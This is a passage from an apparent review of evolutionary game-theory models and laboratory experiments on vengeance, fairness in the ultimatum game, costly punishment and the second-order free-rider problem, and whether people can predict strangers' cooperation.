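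*Equilibrium vengeance* (Friedman and Singh, 2009) models this erosion in a large population. In its trust game, the trustor feels the emotion rather than the trustee. If the trustor doesn't trust the trustee, both get 0. If she trusts him and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1, but she can then lower his payoff by any amount h by giving up ch of her own.

After a betrayal, a trustor with vengefulness v chooses h to maximise

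−1 − ch + v ln h.

The last term represents a feeling and adds nothing to her material payoff. When she has done h units of harm, one more is worth v/h to her and costs her c, so she stops at h = v/c, having spent v in total on revenge. The trustee gets 2 − v/c if he betrays her and 1 if he cooperates, so he cooperates if he knows that v is greater than c. If c is 0.5, for example, she deters him if he knows she would spend more than 0.5 on revenge.

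If trustees read v perfectly and never make mistakes, every trustor with v above the threshold c does equally well. In an early version of the paper, Friedman and Singh (2002) added trustees who sometimes betray by accident, with probability e. Each extra unit of vengefulness then lowers a trustor's payoff by about e, so selection pushes v down towards c. Errors in reading v can stop this fall, because trustees easily mistake a barely vengeful trustor for a harmless one.

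The 2009 version has two types of trustor, harmless ones with v = 0 and vengeful ones with some higher v. Trustees misread a trustor's type with probability

a = ½ exp(−kv²),

where k measures how precisely they read tempers. Suppose that c is 0.5, e is 0.05, v is 2 and trustees misread one trustor in ten. If a tenth of trustors are vengeful, trustees cooperate only with those who look vengeful. Vengeful trustors then average 0.418 and harmless ones −0.036, so the vengeful share grows. Once it passes 75 percent, trustees cooperate with everyone. Vengeful trustors then average 0.760 and harmless ones 0.855, because only the vengeful pay to punish accidents, and the vengeful share shrinks.

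To find where this ends, Friedman and Singh start from perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which all players do what is best given their beliefs and correctly update those beliefs from what they see. They also require that all surviving types earn the same and that no other type could earn more, much as profits even out when firms can freely enter and leave a market. They call the result an evolutionary perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

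In the cooperative equilibrium, both types of trustor trust. Trustees cooperate with everyone who looks vengeful and betray a few of those who look harmless. Since both types make the same move, a trustee can't infer anger from it and must perceive it directly, as Friedman and Singh (2006) pointed out in another early version. The surviving level of vengefulness solves

kv³ + 2kv² + 2 = 2 exp(kv²).

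With c at 0.5 and e at 0.05, the model gives these results:

| Precision of reading (k) | Spent on revenge (v) | Trustors misread | Vengeful trustors | Average payoff of a trustor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.50 | 7% | 64% | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 2.07 | 14% | 67% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 19% | 71% | 0.75 |

When trustees read tempers more precisely, a milder temper is enough to deter them. But they make more mistakes, because mild tempers are harder to recognise.

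In the bottom row, trustees betray vengeful trustors in about 6 percent of dealings and harmless ones in about 11 percent. Each avoided betrayal adds 2 to the trustor's payoff, so deterring betrayals gains her about 0.09 per dealing. Taking revenge for the remaining betrayals lowers her payoff by the same amount.

However, Friedman and Singh's calculation finds only a local peak, so the equilibrium is stable against small changes in vengefulness but not large ones. Against the same trustees, their formula gives a trustor with v = 0.6 an average of 0.753, slightly more than the 0.746 she would earn at v = 1.40. She does better because she still looks vengeful more than half the time and spends much less on revenge.

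A harmless trustor who always looked vengeful would do even better, averaging 0.855. Friedman and Singh call this the Viceroy problem, after the butterfly Frank used as an example of a mimic, and they leave it unsolved for large populations. In a second equilibrium, nobody is vengeful and nobody trusts. This equilibrium is hard to leave because a trustor with v below c lowers their own payoff by taking revenge without deterring anyone. Friedman and Singh suggest that anger may have started in small groups, where repeated dealings could make even mild anger worthwhile.

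### Fair offers when acceptances become known

In the ultimatum game, most proposers offer 40 to 50 percent of the sum, and about half of responders reject offers below 30 percent. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, cite these figures and ask how selection could produce this behaviour.

The model begins with just two possible offers, high and low. "Reasonable" players make the low offer and accept either one, while "fair" players make the high offer and reject the low one. A third type makes the high offer but would accept the low one. Among fair players, this type earns as much as they do, so its numbers can grow by chance until low offers are accepted often enough to earn more than high ones. Reasonable players then take over the population.

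Now suppose that generous proposers sometimes find out who accepts low offers, and that this lowers the average offer they make to those people by an amount a. The third type then earns less than fair players, so it no longer replaces them by chance. In a mixture of fair and reasonable players, the fair ones take over if their initial share of the population exceeds h − a, where h is the high offer and both h and a are fractions of the sum. If the high offer is 40 percent and the average reduction is 10 percentage points, fair players must start as more than 30 percent of the population.

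Nowak and colleagues then simulated 100 players who could offer or demand any share. In each generation, a player made and received about 50 offers. Proposers offered the smaller of two amounts: their usual offer or the lowest offer they knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten, they offered slightly less. When nobody heard about earlier deals, offers and demands fell almost to zero. As more players heard about each accepted deal, both rose towards half.

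Offers stopped at half because Nowak and colleagues did not let players demand more as responders than they kept for themselves as proposers. Without this restriction, they note, proposers who know exactly what responders will accept end up offering almost everything, so information alone doesn't make the result fair.

The information in these simulations is a record of past deals, so even a responder who cares only about money has a reason to refuse low offers while others are watching. Akdeniz and van Veelen describe a 2003 experiment in which Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher let proposers see what responders had accepted before. Responders demanded more when proposers could see this record, but they did not accept every offer even when proposers couldn't. Akdeniz and van Veelen consider this consistent with genuine commitment in some people, and they suggest that exaggerating one's commitment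 is worthwhile only if such people exist.

### Fair offers without any observation

Other models produce generous offers even though proposers learn nothing about responders. In 1995 John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson argued that people make mistakes more often when they have less to lose. A responder who refuses a tiny offer loses very little, while a proposer whose offer is too small may lose almost the whole sum. Responders will therefore vary more than proposers, and proposers do better to offer enough to satisfy the more demanding responders.

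Rand, Tarnita and colleagues let chance affect which strategies spread in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013). In their simulations, a player's chance of being copied is proportional to exp(sπ), where π is the player's average payoff and s is the strength of selection. Sometimes the copier mutates, adopting a random strategy instead. In one of their settings, s is 0.1 and about 6 percent of copies are mutations. A player who earns 1 is then only 5 percent more likely to be copied than one who earns 0.5. The most common strategy in this setting is to make generous offers and refuse low ones. When selection is very strong, offers and demands fall to the lowest level available.

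Rand and colleagues found many combinations of selection strength and mutation rate that match the laboratory averages. But in their model, each mutant's offer and demand are random amounts between 0 and 100 percent. If a population's demands have fallen to 10 percent, nine in ten mutants will demand more, so mutation itself pushes demands up. In *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2023) conclude that such bias drives the results of both the 1995 and 2013 models.

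Rand and colleagues had also tried mutants that differ only slightly from their parents, and reported qualitatively similar results. *Mutation-selection equilibria for the ultimatum game*, also by Akdeniz and van Veelen, finds that offers and demands are considerably lower with such mutants. The model could match the laboratory averages only if selection were so weak that the match would no longer support the model. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that with stronger selection, the model needs unreasonably high mutation rates to match them.

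Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that responders in the laboratory know that refusing loses them money. They accept the loss to get even with the proposer, so their refusals are not mistakes. High mutation rates may look more plausible if mutations represent people who are experimenting or are confused about which strategies others are using, but that interpretation does not fit these refusals.

### What people refuse

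People might refuse low offers simply because they dislike having less than someone else. In a well-known model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a responder who gets x while the proposer gets a larger amount y values the outcome at

x − α(y − x),

where α measures her dislike of being behind. If α is 2/3, an offer of 1 euro out of 4 is worth 1 − (2/3) × 2 = −1/3 to her. Refusing is worth 0, so she refuses. She would do the same whoever or whatever had proposed the division.

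Real responders do care who made an offer. Sally Blount found in 1995 that they rejected fewer low offers when a computer had generated them. In 2003 Armin Falk and colleagues found that responders rejected an unequal offer more often when the proposer could have chosen an equal split than when the only alternative was even more unequal. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite both results as evidence against a fixed dislike of inequality. The results are also what we would expect if refusal serves to influence proposers, because the threat of refusal can't change what a computer offers or make a proposer choose a fair split that isn't available.

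Deterrence doesn't explain every refusal, though. In an experiment Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues published in 2009, a responder who refused gave up only her own share, and the proposer kept his. Some responders still refused, even though this increased the inequality. An angry disposition could produce such refusals if it also operates when it has no effect on the other person.

Selection may also favour agents that respond to how others treat them over agents that care about equality. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2007) modelled agents who play both the ultimatum game and the dictator game, in which one player divides the sum and the other has no say. Each agent had to have the same preferences in both games. The agents evolved a strong preference for reciprocity but little interest in equality as such.

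The strength of the reaction varies between societies. Joseph Henrich and colleagues studied 15 small-scale societies and found that people in almost all of them made lower offers and demanded less than subjects from rich Western countries. Akdeniz and van Veelen see this as a difference of degree, because people in the small-scale societies also had some idea of an unfair offer.

### Who benefits from anger?

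Like guilt in the trust game, anger can benefit both players, as it does in Friedman and Singh's model. In a 2004 experiment by Tore Ellingsen and Magnus Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which grew to 100. The other player proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could reject the proposal. When investors could threaten to reject low offers, they received better ones, and more of them invested. Letting the other player make a promise worked even better.

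In the ordinary ultimatum game, the money players secure through anger may not go where it does the most good. In 1996 John Kagel and colleagues had players divide chips that were worth three times as much to one of them as to the other. A norm that served the group would give more chips to the player for whom they were worth more, but players gave that person fewer.

Commitment can also leave people worse off overall. Akdeniz and van Veelen give the example of a mafia boss who destroys businesses that don't pay him enough protection money. Suppose he would burn down a shop worth €100,000, even though doing so would cost him €5,000. If the owner knows this, she does better to pay him €20,000 than to refuse. The boss gains €20,000 without producing anything, and he may already be much richer than she is. If she refuses, he burns down the shop and they lose €105,000 between them. His willingness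 to act at a loss still benefits him as long as enough owners believe in it and pay.

Free choice of partner helps sincere trustees but puts angry people at a disadvantage. A proposer dividing 4 euros keeps 3 instead of 2 if he can avoid a responder who insists on 2 and find one who accepts 1. The angry responder then gets nothing, while the accommodating one gets 1 euro. Similarly, an opportunist in Friedman and Singh's game would rather deal with a harmless trustor, whom he can cheat for a payoff of 2, than with a vengeful one who leaves him with 1. Anger therefore brings the largest gains when the other party can't go elsewhere, such as a shopkeeper who can't move her shop out of the boss's territory.

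## Punishment in groups and the second-order free rider, 1986 to 2026

When revenge deters offences between two people, the avenger benefits. In a group, everyone benefits from the deterrence, but only the punishers bear the burden of providing it. A second-order free rider contributes to a common good but leaves others to punish cheats. Such people should do better than punishers and replace them, but researchers have proposed at least eight reasons why this might not happen.

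The standard setting is the public goods game. Suppose five people can each put 1 euro into a fund, which is tripled and shared equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. Each contributor gets back 0.60 euros from their own contribution, so contributing costs them 0.40 euros net. If everyone contributes, each person gains 2 euros, and if nobody does, nobody gains anything.

Now let any contributor pay 0.10 to fine a cheat 0.30. The table shows what happens to one person who considers cheating while the other four contribute:

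| Punishers among the other four | His gain if he cheats | His gain if he contributes | Each punisher's gain if he cheats | Gain of each other contributor if he cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.00 | – | 1.40 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 1.30 | – |

A member does better by contributing than by cheating only if at least two others punish. But contributors who don't punish do as well as the punishers in their group when nobody cheats, and better by 0.10 for each cheat.

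This small difference is enough to undermine cooperation. Suppose that everyone in a large population contributes and punishes, that groups of five form at random, and that each person forgets to contribute one time in twenty. Punishing these lapses lowers each person's payoff by about 0.02 per game. Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, avoid this loss, so they spread. At first, the average fine still exceeds the 0.40 that a cheat saves by not contributing. Once punishers make up less than a third of the population, it falls below 0.40 and cheats spread too. The remaining punishers then have many people to fine, so they earn the least.

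Price and colleagues (2002) conclude that punishment is itself a public good, so everyone has a reason to leave it to others. Punishment leaves both the punisher and the cheat worse off, so between the two of them it looks more like spite than generosity. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* nevertheless calls it altruistic, because it improves the relative position of everyone else in the game.

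The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *The rationale and characteristics of sanction systems* argues that vengeful feelings automatically solve the public good problem of sanctioning, because angry people don't weigh what they lose by punishing. Anger may solve the problem for the person deciding whether to punish, but selection acts on the 0.02 whether or not anyone thinks about it.

### What people do in the laboratory

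Toshio Yamagishi published an early experiment on this problem in 1986, with 48 groups of four. His subjects could contribute to a common good and also to a punishment fund (Ramalingam 2014, *An individualistic approach to institution formation*). The money in the fund determined the fine for whoever had contributed least to the common good. Subjects who had said in a questionnaire that they didn't trust people contributed less to the common good than trusting subjects did when there were no sanctions, but they paid more into the punishment fund when there was one. Yamagishi concluded that people will pay for sanctions when they expect voluntary cooperation to fail.

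In 2002 Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported a game with 240 students in groups of four. Each student had 20 money units per round, and every unit contributed to the group returned 0.4 to each member. The groups changed after every round so nobody met the same person twice. In half of the rounds, students could give up one unit to deduct three from another group member. In the last round with punishment, 39 percent contributed all 20 units, while 59 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it. Macmillan's *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a textbook chart of the data, shows cooperation rising from round to round with punishment and falling without it.

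More than four in five students punished someone at least once, although only strangers could benefit if the free rider then behaved better. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to anger. Students said they would be angry at free riders, but the questions were about imagined situations.

Fehr and Gächter's students learned after each round how much others had fined them. In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak withheld this information until the end of the session. Their subjects still paid to punish, which suggests that they enjoyed it. Others continued to contribute, perhaps because they correctly expected fines. Punishment can therefore deter cheats who don't see it, if they already expect it. Neither experiment explains how a willingness to punish strangers survives selection.

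### Punishing those who don't punish

One remedy is to treat failure to punish as another offence. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson modelled "moralists", who punish cheats and anyone who fails to punish when they should. In the group of five, someone who ignores a cheat saves 0.10 but loses 1.20 in fines if the other four are moralists. The moralists' rule also covers failure to punish a non-punisher, and so on at every further level, so it avoids an endless series of separate rules.

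The weakness of this solution is that punishment can sustain useless customs as well as cooperation, hence the paper's title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Suppose a custom requires everyone to burn 0.40 euros in a ritual that benefits nobody, and anyone who refuses pays 1.20 euros in fines. Each person does best to obey while the others enforce the custom, even though the whole group would be better off if everyone abandoned it.

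Moralists also have trouble spreading when they are rare. In a group with four cheats, a lone moralist loses 0.40 by contributing and another 0.40 by punishing. Each cheat loses only 0.30 in fines, which is less than he saves by not contributing. Boyd and Richerson's model can therefore explain why a norm lasts once most people enforce it, but not why people began to enforce it or why they chose a useful norm.

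### Copying the majority, and competition between groups

Joseph Henrich and Boyd proposed in 2001 that people preserve punishment by copying whatever most others do. Even a weak tendency to copy the majority can be enough, because punishing reduces a person's payoff only slightly when almost everyone contributes. In the example above, contributing reduces the payoff by 0.40 per game, but punishing occasional lapses reduces it by only 0.02. If people also forget to punish one time in twenty, punishing those who forgot reduces it by about 0.004.

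In a simplified version of this idea, the share x of people who follow a norm rises when

α(2x − 1) > (1 − α)d,

where d is the cost of following the norm and α is the weight people put on copying the majority rather than copying high earners. When nearly everyone follows the norm, 2x − 1 is close to 1. Contributing without any punishment then survives only if α is above 29 percent. Punishing lapses survives if α is above 2 percent, and while people punish, contributing pays for itself.

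Conformity also protects cheating where most people cheat, so the model doesn't explain how cooperation became common. And it supports punishment as a custom rather than as an inborn disposition, because children can copy the majority's customs but inherit genes only from their parents.

Competition between groups can explain why useful norms spread. In 2003, Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson simulated conflicts in which groups with fewer cheats tended to win and replace the losers. A cheat gains 0.40 per game in a group of contributors who never punish, so competition between groups has to be strong to offset that advantage. In a group of punishers, a second-order free rider gains only 0.02, which much weaker competition can offset. Punishment allowed cooperation to survive in considerably larger groups in the simulations.

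Competition between groups can favour punishment only if the groups remain different from each other. Migrants bring second-order free riders into groups of punishers, and if enough people move, every group ends up with a similar mixture and competition no longer favours punishers. Whether punishment spreads also depends on how often one group replaces another, which is hard to establish for early human societies.

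### Withholding help

Refusing to help a cheat can deter cheating without leaving the refuser worse off. Karthik Panchanathan and Boyd built a model on this idea in 2004. After the public goods game, group members sometimes need each other's help. Suppose a helper gives up 0.20 and the recipient gains 0.60. If members refuse to help anyone who has cheated, a cheat saves 0.40 by not contributing to the public good but loses 0.60 the next time he needs help. Each refuser saves 0.20, so nobody gains by leaving the sanction to others.

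The group has to know who cheated and why someone refused to help. Otherwise a person who justly refuses to help a cheat looks stingy, and may lose the group's help herself. Nothing forces people to connect the two games, either. If they judged each other only on how they gave help, cheats in the public goods game would lose nothing, and no individual could change that custom alone.

García and Traulsen's (2025) review of evolutionary models, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, suggests that this is a serious difficulty. It discusses games where agents help according to reputation. Cooperation thrives when the modeller gives every agent the same suitable rule for judging others, and agents inherit only their way of acting on those judgements, of which there are four. If agents also inherit one of sixteen rules for judging, there are 64 possible strategies and cooperation collapses.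 Agents with different rules often behave identically and earn the same, so selection doesn't preserve the rules that protect cooperation.

### The option to stay out

Christoph Hauert and colleagues found in 2007 that punishers can become common if people are free not to take part in the public goods game. In their model, a "loner" stays out and receives a modest but certain income, say 1 euro. That is less than the 2 euros each person earns when everyone contributes, but more than the 0 euros each earns when everyone cheats.

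Even without punishment, the option to stay out stops cheats from taking over permanently. Cheats replace contributors, and loners then replace cheats. When most people stay out, the few who take part play in very small groups. If only two people share the tripled fund, each contributor gets back 1.50 euros for every euro they put in, so contributing is profitable whatever the other person does. Contributors therefore return, followed by cheats, and the cycle repeats.

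If contributors who punish cheats enter a population of loners, they can remain for a long time because a few cheats cannot invade them. Second-order free riders, who contribute but don't punish, may slowly replace the punishers and let cheats back in, but loners can then replace the cheats and allow punishers to spread again. García and Traulsen report that punishers are the most common type in the long run.

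This result depends on an assumption that only contributors punish, and only cheats get punished. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, removed it. Their agents could contribute, cheat or stay out, and could punish any combination of the three types, which gives 24 strategies. Rand and Nowak averaged the results over 100,000 random choices of payoffs:

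| Punishment allowed | Average share of contributors |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Only contributors may punish, and only cheats | 87% |
| Anyone may punish anyone | 34% |

When all 24 strategies are available, agents use punishment to protect whatever strategy they already follow. Contributors would normally replace loners, but loners who punish contributors can keep them out. Cheats protect themselves in the same way by punishing loners. Agents punish contributors about as often as they punish cheats. Everyone would earn more if nobody punished, but an agent that gives up punishment alone becomes vulnerable.

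García and Traulsen trace the collapse to the loners. If the game represents a group hunt, someone who stayed at home can't easily see which hunters did their share, so it is reasonable to assume that loners neither punish nor get punished. That leaves nine strategies, and cheats can still punish contributors. When selection is strong, cooperation is as common with these nine strategies as in the original model with four. In this model, then, cooperation survives when cheats punish contributors but collapses when loners and participants can punish each other.

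### Who punishes contributors?

Some people punish contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment. In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter reported public goods experiments with 1,120 people in 16 cities. Antisocial punishment was rare in places such as Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat. In some cities there was enough of it to cancel the benefits of allowing punishment.

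Some of this is revenge by people who have been fined, but Rand and Nowak say explicit retaliation can't account for all of it. They suggest that some low contributors in the laboratory are loners who can't opt out. In two online experiments, they found that people who took a fixed payment when they could opt out also contributed less when they had to play, and punished high contributors more. This fits their model, though they accept that other explanations are possible.

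Rand and Nowak's model fits less well when nobody can opt out. Cheats who punish contributors are then always the most common type, and cooperation never does better than cheating. Rand and Nowak infer that the dispositions people bring to the laboratory must have evolved in somewhat different conditions.

### Paying in advance, or waiting for others

A group can also collect money for punishment before anyone has cheated, as Yamagishi's subjects did. Karl Sigmund and colleagues modelled this in 2010, in a game where people could again stay out. If the group never punishes people who don't pay for enforcement, individual punishers do better than those who pay into a pool, because the pool costs money even when nobody cheats. But if the group also fines people who haven't paid into the pool, payers take over. Second-order free riders are easy to identify in a pool because they haven't paid,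 whereas with individual punishment they look the same as punishers until someone cheats.

A pool is therefore stable but sometimes wasteful, and it depends on fining people who contribute to the common good but don't pay for enforcement. Some later models avoid the problem by assuming that an institution already has money. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025), for example, gives the institution a fixed budget per person to enforce agreements made in advance, and finds that rewards for compliance work better than fines.

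Boyd, Gintis and Bowles proposed another arrangement in 2010, in which people first signal that they are willing to punish, and punish only if enough others have signalled too. A lone moralist would lose 0.40 by punishing four cheats without deterring any of them, but if he waits for a quorum, he loses only the small amount it takes to signal. Boyd and colleagues also assumed that each punisher loses less when more people join in. Under these conditions, punishers can spread from small numbers if group members are modestly related.

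But someone who signals and then doesn't help punish does even better. This person is a mimic like those in the trust game, and the arrangement lasts only if signalling reduces the signaller's fitness enough, or if the others can punish anyone who doesn't turn up.

Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, report experiments that combine features of both arrangements. Groups of ten students played ten rounds, and in each round a student could put up to 50 cents into a fund that doubled. Each student netted 50 cents if everyone contributed fully, but a single cheat netted 90 cents and left the others with 40. Students could also choose to punish. Each punisher took 10 cents from every cheat, so four were needed to make cheating unprofitable. Punishers paid for this choice whether or not anyone had cheated.

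Each group then passed its experience to the next, through written advice or returning members. When punishing cost 1 cent, the number of punishers first fell close to zero in all four series of groups, then rose. In three of the series it levelled off at an average between four and five. The fourth ended early, with four punishers in its last group. When punishing cost 2 or 5 cents, the number usually stayed too low to deter anyone.

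The cost of punishing mattered because a cheat who started contributing fully would bring each member an extra 10 cents per round. To recover her money in the next round, a punisher who paid 1 cent had to raise the chance of converting one cheat by 10 percentage points, and one who paid 5 cents had to raise it by 50.

The experimenters announced only the number of punishers, so nobody could reward the punishers or fine those who didn't punish. Strategic free riders still earned slightly more than others, so the results don't show that punishment would survive selection. Baum and Richerson expect that this advantage would eventually erode cooperation unless groups competed with each other. They note that the results may not extend beyond American students.

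### A reputation for punishing

Punishing can benefit the punisher if people treat known punishers better. Miguel dos Santos, Daniel Rankin and Claus Wedekind modelled this in 2011, and Christian Hilbe and Traulsen developed the idea in 2012. Opportunists cooperate with people known to punish cheats but exploit people known not to. Hilbe and Traulsen found that antisocial punishment, in which people punish contributors, then disappears as well. A reputation for punishing contributors gives others no reason to contribute, so it isn't worth acquiring.

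Suppose opportunists in the group of five contribute only when they know that at least two other members punish. If the group has one known punisher and four opportunists, only the punisher contributes. Each opportunist receives 0.60 euros from that contribution and pays a fine of 0.30, which leaves her with 0.30. If one of the opportunists had been a known punisher instead, everyone would have contributed and she would have earned 2 euros. She gains because the others change their behaviour, just as the sincere trustee gains when trustors can see that he is sincere.

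Second-order free riders don't disappear completely, because a third member gains nothing by punishing if two others already do. With the same mistakes as before, known punishers spread once they make up about 11 percent of the population and level off at about 85 percent. The rest are opportunists who leave the punishing to others but usually contribute.

This solution works less well in large groups, where one more punisher rarely changes the outcome. It also depends on others learning who punishes. Someone who punishes only when people are watching gets the same reputation while punishing less often.

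Punishing might also show that a person is trustworthy. Jillian Jordan and colleagues tested this in 2016 by letting people pay to punish someone who had treated a stranger selfishly, then having them play a trust game with a new partner. Partners trusted punishers more, and punishers returned more money. When people could also help the stranger directly, partners judged trustworthiness less by punishment and more by help.

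Like other signs of sincerity, punishment is reliable only if it burdens opportunists more than honest people. Jordan and colleagues argue that it often does, because the same circumstances can reward both punishing and honesty. Someone who expects to deal with his neighbours for a long time, for instance, gains more both from deterring offences and from keeping his word. But Nichola Raihani and Redouan Bshary's 2019 review *Punishment* cites a one-shot public goods experiment in which free riders punished as much as cooperators.

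People also care about why someone punishes. In the first experiment in Alam and Rai's *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), one player decided whether to keep $20 or split it equally with another, and in some versions a third player could punish the first by taking money from them. About 58 percent shared when there was no punisher, 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, and 49 percent when the punisher received a bonus for punishing.

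In a second experiment, payment made punishers more active. Paid punishers punished 72 percent of selfish decisions, compared with 51 percent for unpaid punishers, but they also punished 23 percent of fair decisions, compared with 8 percent. Sharing fell as soon as paid punishers appeared, before they had punished anyone. In a third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the game so that selfish players always lost money and fair players never did. People facing paid punishers still shared less over all eight rounds. Payment mattered much less when the rules allowed punishers to punish only selfish players.

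Alam and Rai conclude that people respond to what punishment reveals about the punisher's motives, as well as to the fine. This could be a problem for the reputation models, because a good reputation is also a reward for punishing, and people may trust a punisher less if they suspect that reputation is the motive. Alam and Rai tested only monetary payments and leave other kinds of reward to later research.

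### Who has to know?

Every proposal requires somebody to know who cheated. They differ in whether others also need to know who punishes:

| Solution | Must others know who punishes? | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Punishing non-punishers | Yes | Who let a cheat go unpunished |
| Pooled sanctions | Yes | Who paid into the pool |
| Quorum | Yes | How many are ready to punish, before they act |
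| Reputation for punishing | Yes | Who has punished, and whom |
| Copying the majority | No | What most people do |
| Competition between groups | No | Nothing more |
| Withheld help | No | Whether a refusal to help was justified |
| Option to stay out | No | Nothing more |

In the first four solutions, people who punish do better because others treat them differently from those who don't. This makes punishment a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it also gives opportunists a reason to look like punishers. They can signal that they will punish and then not take part, or punish only in front of witnesses. A pool is harder to cheat because others check the payment itself. In the last four solutions, punishers receive no special treatment, so nobody gains by pretending to be one. Willingness to punish then survives only if second-order free riders have too small an advantage to displace punishers,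 or if some other process keeps reintroducing them.

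## Can people read one another?, 1993 to 2021

Frank's account of guilt requires people to recognise honest partners they have never dealt with before. Since 1993, researchers have tested this by asking people to predict how strangers will act in games played for real money. People who have talked with a stranger about the game usually predict slightly better than chance. Those who have seen only a photograph or a video, or who talked without knowing that a game would follow, often do no better than chance.

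### Thirty minutes of conversation

Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan published the first of these experiments in 1993. They put 99 students who didn't know each other into groups of three and let them talk for half an hour. The students knew that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two. They could promise to cooperate, but nobody would enforce the promise. The payoffs, in dollars, were half of those in Frank's book, so defecting against a cooperator earned $3 instead of $2. Each student chose in private and predicted what the other two would do:

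| | Cooperated | Defected |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to cooperate | 130 | 31 |
| Predicted to defect | 16 | 21 |

The students cooperated in 74 percent of these decisions and predicted 76 percent of them correctly. Someone who always predicted cooperation would have been right almost as often, but would never have spotted a defector. Of the people the students expected to defect, 57 percent did so, compared with 26 percent of players overall.

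Suppose trustors in the trust game judged as well as these students and sent money to everyone they expected to be honest. They would trust 89 percent of sincere trustees and 60 percent of opportunists. A sincere trustee earns 2 euros when trusted and an opportunist earns 6, so sincere trustees would average 1.78 euros and opportunists 3.58. Opportunists would lose their advantage only if trustors trusted them less than a third as often as they trusted sincere trustees. The gap of 29 percentage points corresponds roughly to an observability of 0.3. That can preserve some sincere trustees if trustors are otherwise wary, but it is well below the 2/3 at which sincere trustees take over.

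### Later experiments

Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three similar experiments with students and reanalysed one that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002. They measured accuracy as the odds that people predict cooperation from someone who cooperates, divided by the odds that they predict it from someone who defects. This odds ratio is 1 when predictions are no better than chance.

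| Experiment | Conversation | Players | Predictions | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 10 minutes in pairs | 143 | 394 | 2.58 (1.67 to 4.00) |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 25 minutes in groups of 3 or 4 | 60 | 168 | 0.90 (0.47 to 1.73) |
| Sparks and colleagues, second | 30 minutes in groups of 3 | 84 | 167 | 2.19 (1.03 to 4.64) |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 10 to 20 minutes in groups of 2 or 3 | 158 | 283 | 4.00 (1.69 to 9.50) |

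Sparks and colleagues combined these with the 1993 experiment and a 2012 experiment by Lawrence Ian Reed and colleagues, in which 158 people talked in pairs for ten minutes. The pooled odds ratio was 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. It falls to 1.99 without the third experiment, in which players later learned what their partners had done and so had a reputation to protect. The results vary between experiments by more than chance would explain. The only experiment in which people showed no accuracy had the largest groups, and Sparks and colleagues suggest that people may judge better when they can give each partner more attention.

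The pooled figure excludes players who announced they would defect. Their partners always believed them, so including them would raise the accuracy without showing that anyone could detect deception.

An odds ratio of 2.19 is low for the trust game. It means that if people predict cooperation from 80 percent of cooperators, they also predict it from about 65 percent of defectors. Sincere trustees earn as much as opportunists only if trustors trust them three times as often. At this odds ratio, trustors can never trust them more than 2.19 times as often, however cautious the trustors are. Sincere trustees could earn as much only if some signs were far more reliable than the average, like the signs in Frank's model that no opportunist could imitate.

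### Intentions and dispositions

Someone who correctly predicts a partner's choice may have read a lasting disposition, or only an intention formed that afternoon. Commitment requires a lasting disposition, because an honest intention may disappear once the hitchhiker reaches town.

Experiments in which players discuss the game first can't easily show whether players can read individuals or only know how their group's conversation went. Suppose one group gets on well and agrees to cooperate, while another has an awkward conversation and agrees on nothing. Members of the first group will cooperate and expect cooperation, and members of the second will do neither. Their predictions will be accurate overall even if nobody can tell which members of their own group are more likely to cooperate.

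Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, removed this possibility by not mentioning the game until the conversation was over. They had 105 students talk for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. The students then cooperated in 66 percent of their decisions. They guessed 109 of their partners' 206 decisions correctly, and guessing at random would have got 108 right.

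Over 90 percent of the players treated both partners the same way, so there was something to detect. But 87 percent of players' guesses about a partner matched their own choice towards that partner, so they seem to have assumed that others would act as they did. They may also have trusted the wrong people, since after allowing for the guesser's own choice, players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits such as manipulating others.

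Manson and colleagues then showed videos of the conversations to other students. Those who learned about the game only after watching guessed 228 of 409 decisions correctly, against 210 expected by chance. Those who knew about it beforehand guessed 213 of 411 correctly, against 207 expected. The first result fell just short of statistical significance. It came entirely from people judging the opposite sex, which the experimenters had not predicted, so it needs to be replicated before it counts as strong evidence.

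Two other experiments with unannounced games found stronger evidence that people can read one another. Masako Kikuchi and colleagues reported in 1997 that only people who scored high on general trust in others could predict their partners' choices after talking about a neutral topic. In 2012 David DeSteno and colleagues found that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. People who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, or touched their hands or face gave their partners less money afterwards. The team also programmed a humanlike robot to make these gestures, and people expected it to give less than when it made other gestures.

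The robot experiment shows that people respond to the gestures, but not that the gestures predict how a person will behave. Manson and colleagues used DeSteno's instructions to count the gestures in their own videos. Players who made the gestures more often were no more likely to defect, and their partners didn't expect them to be.
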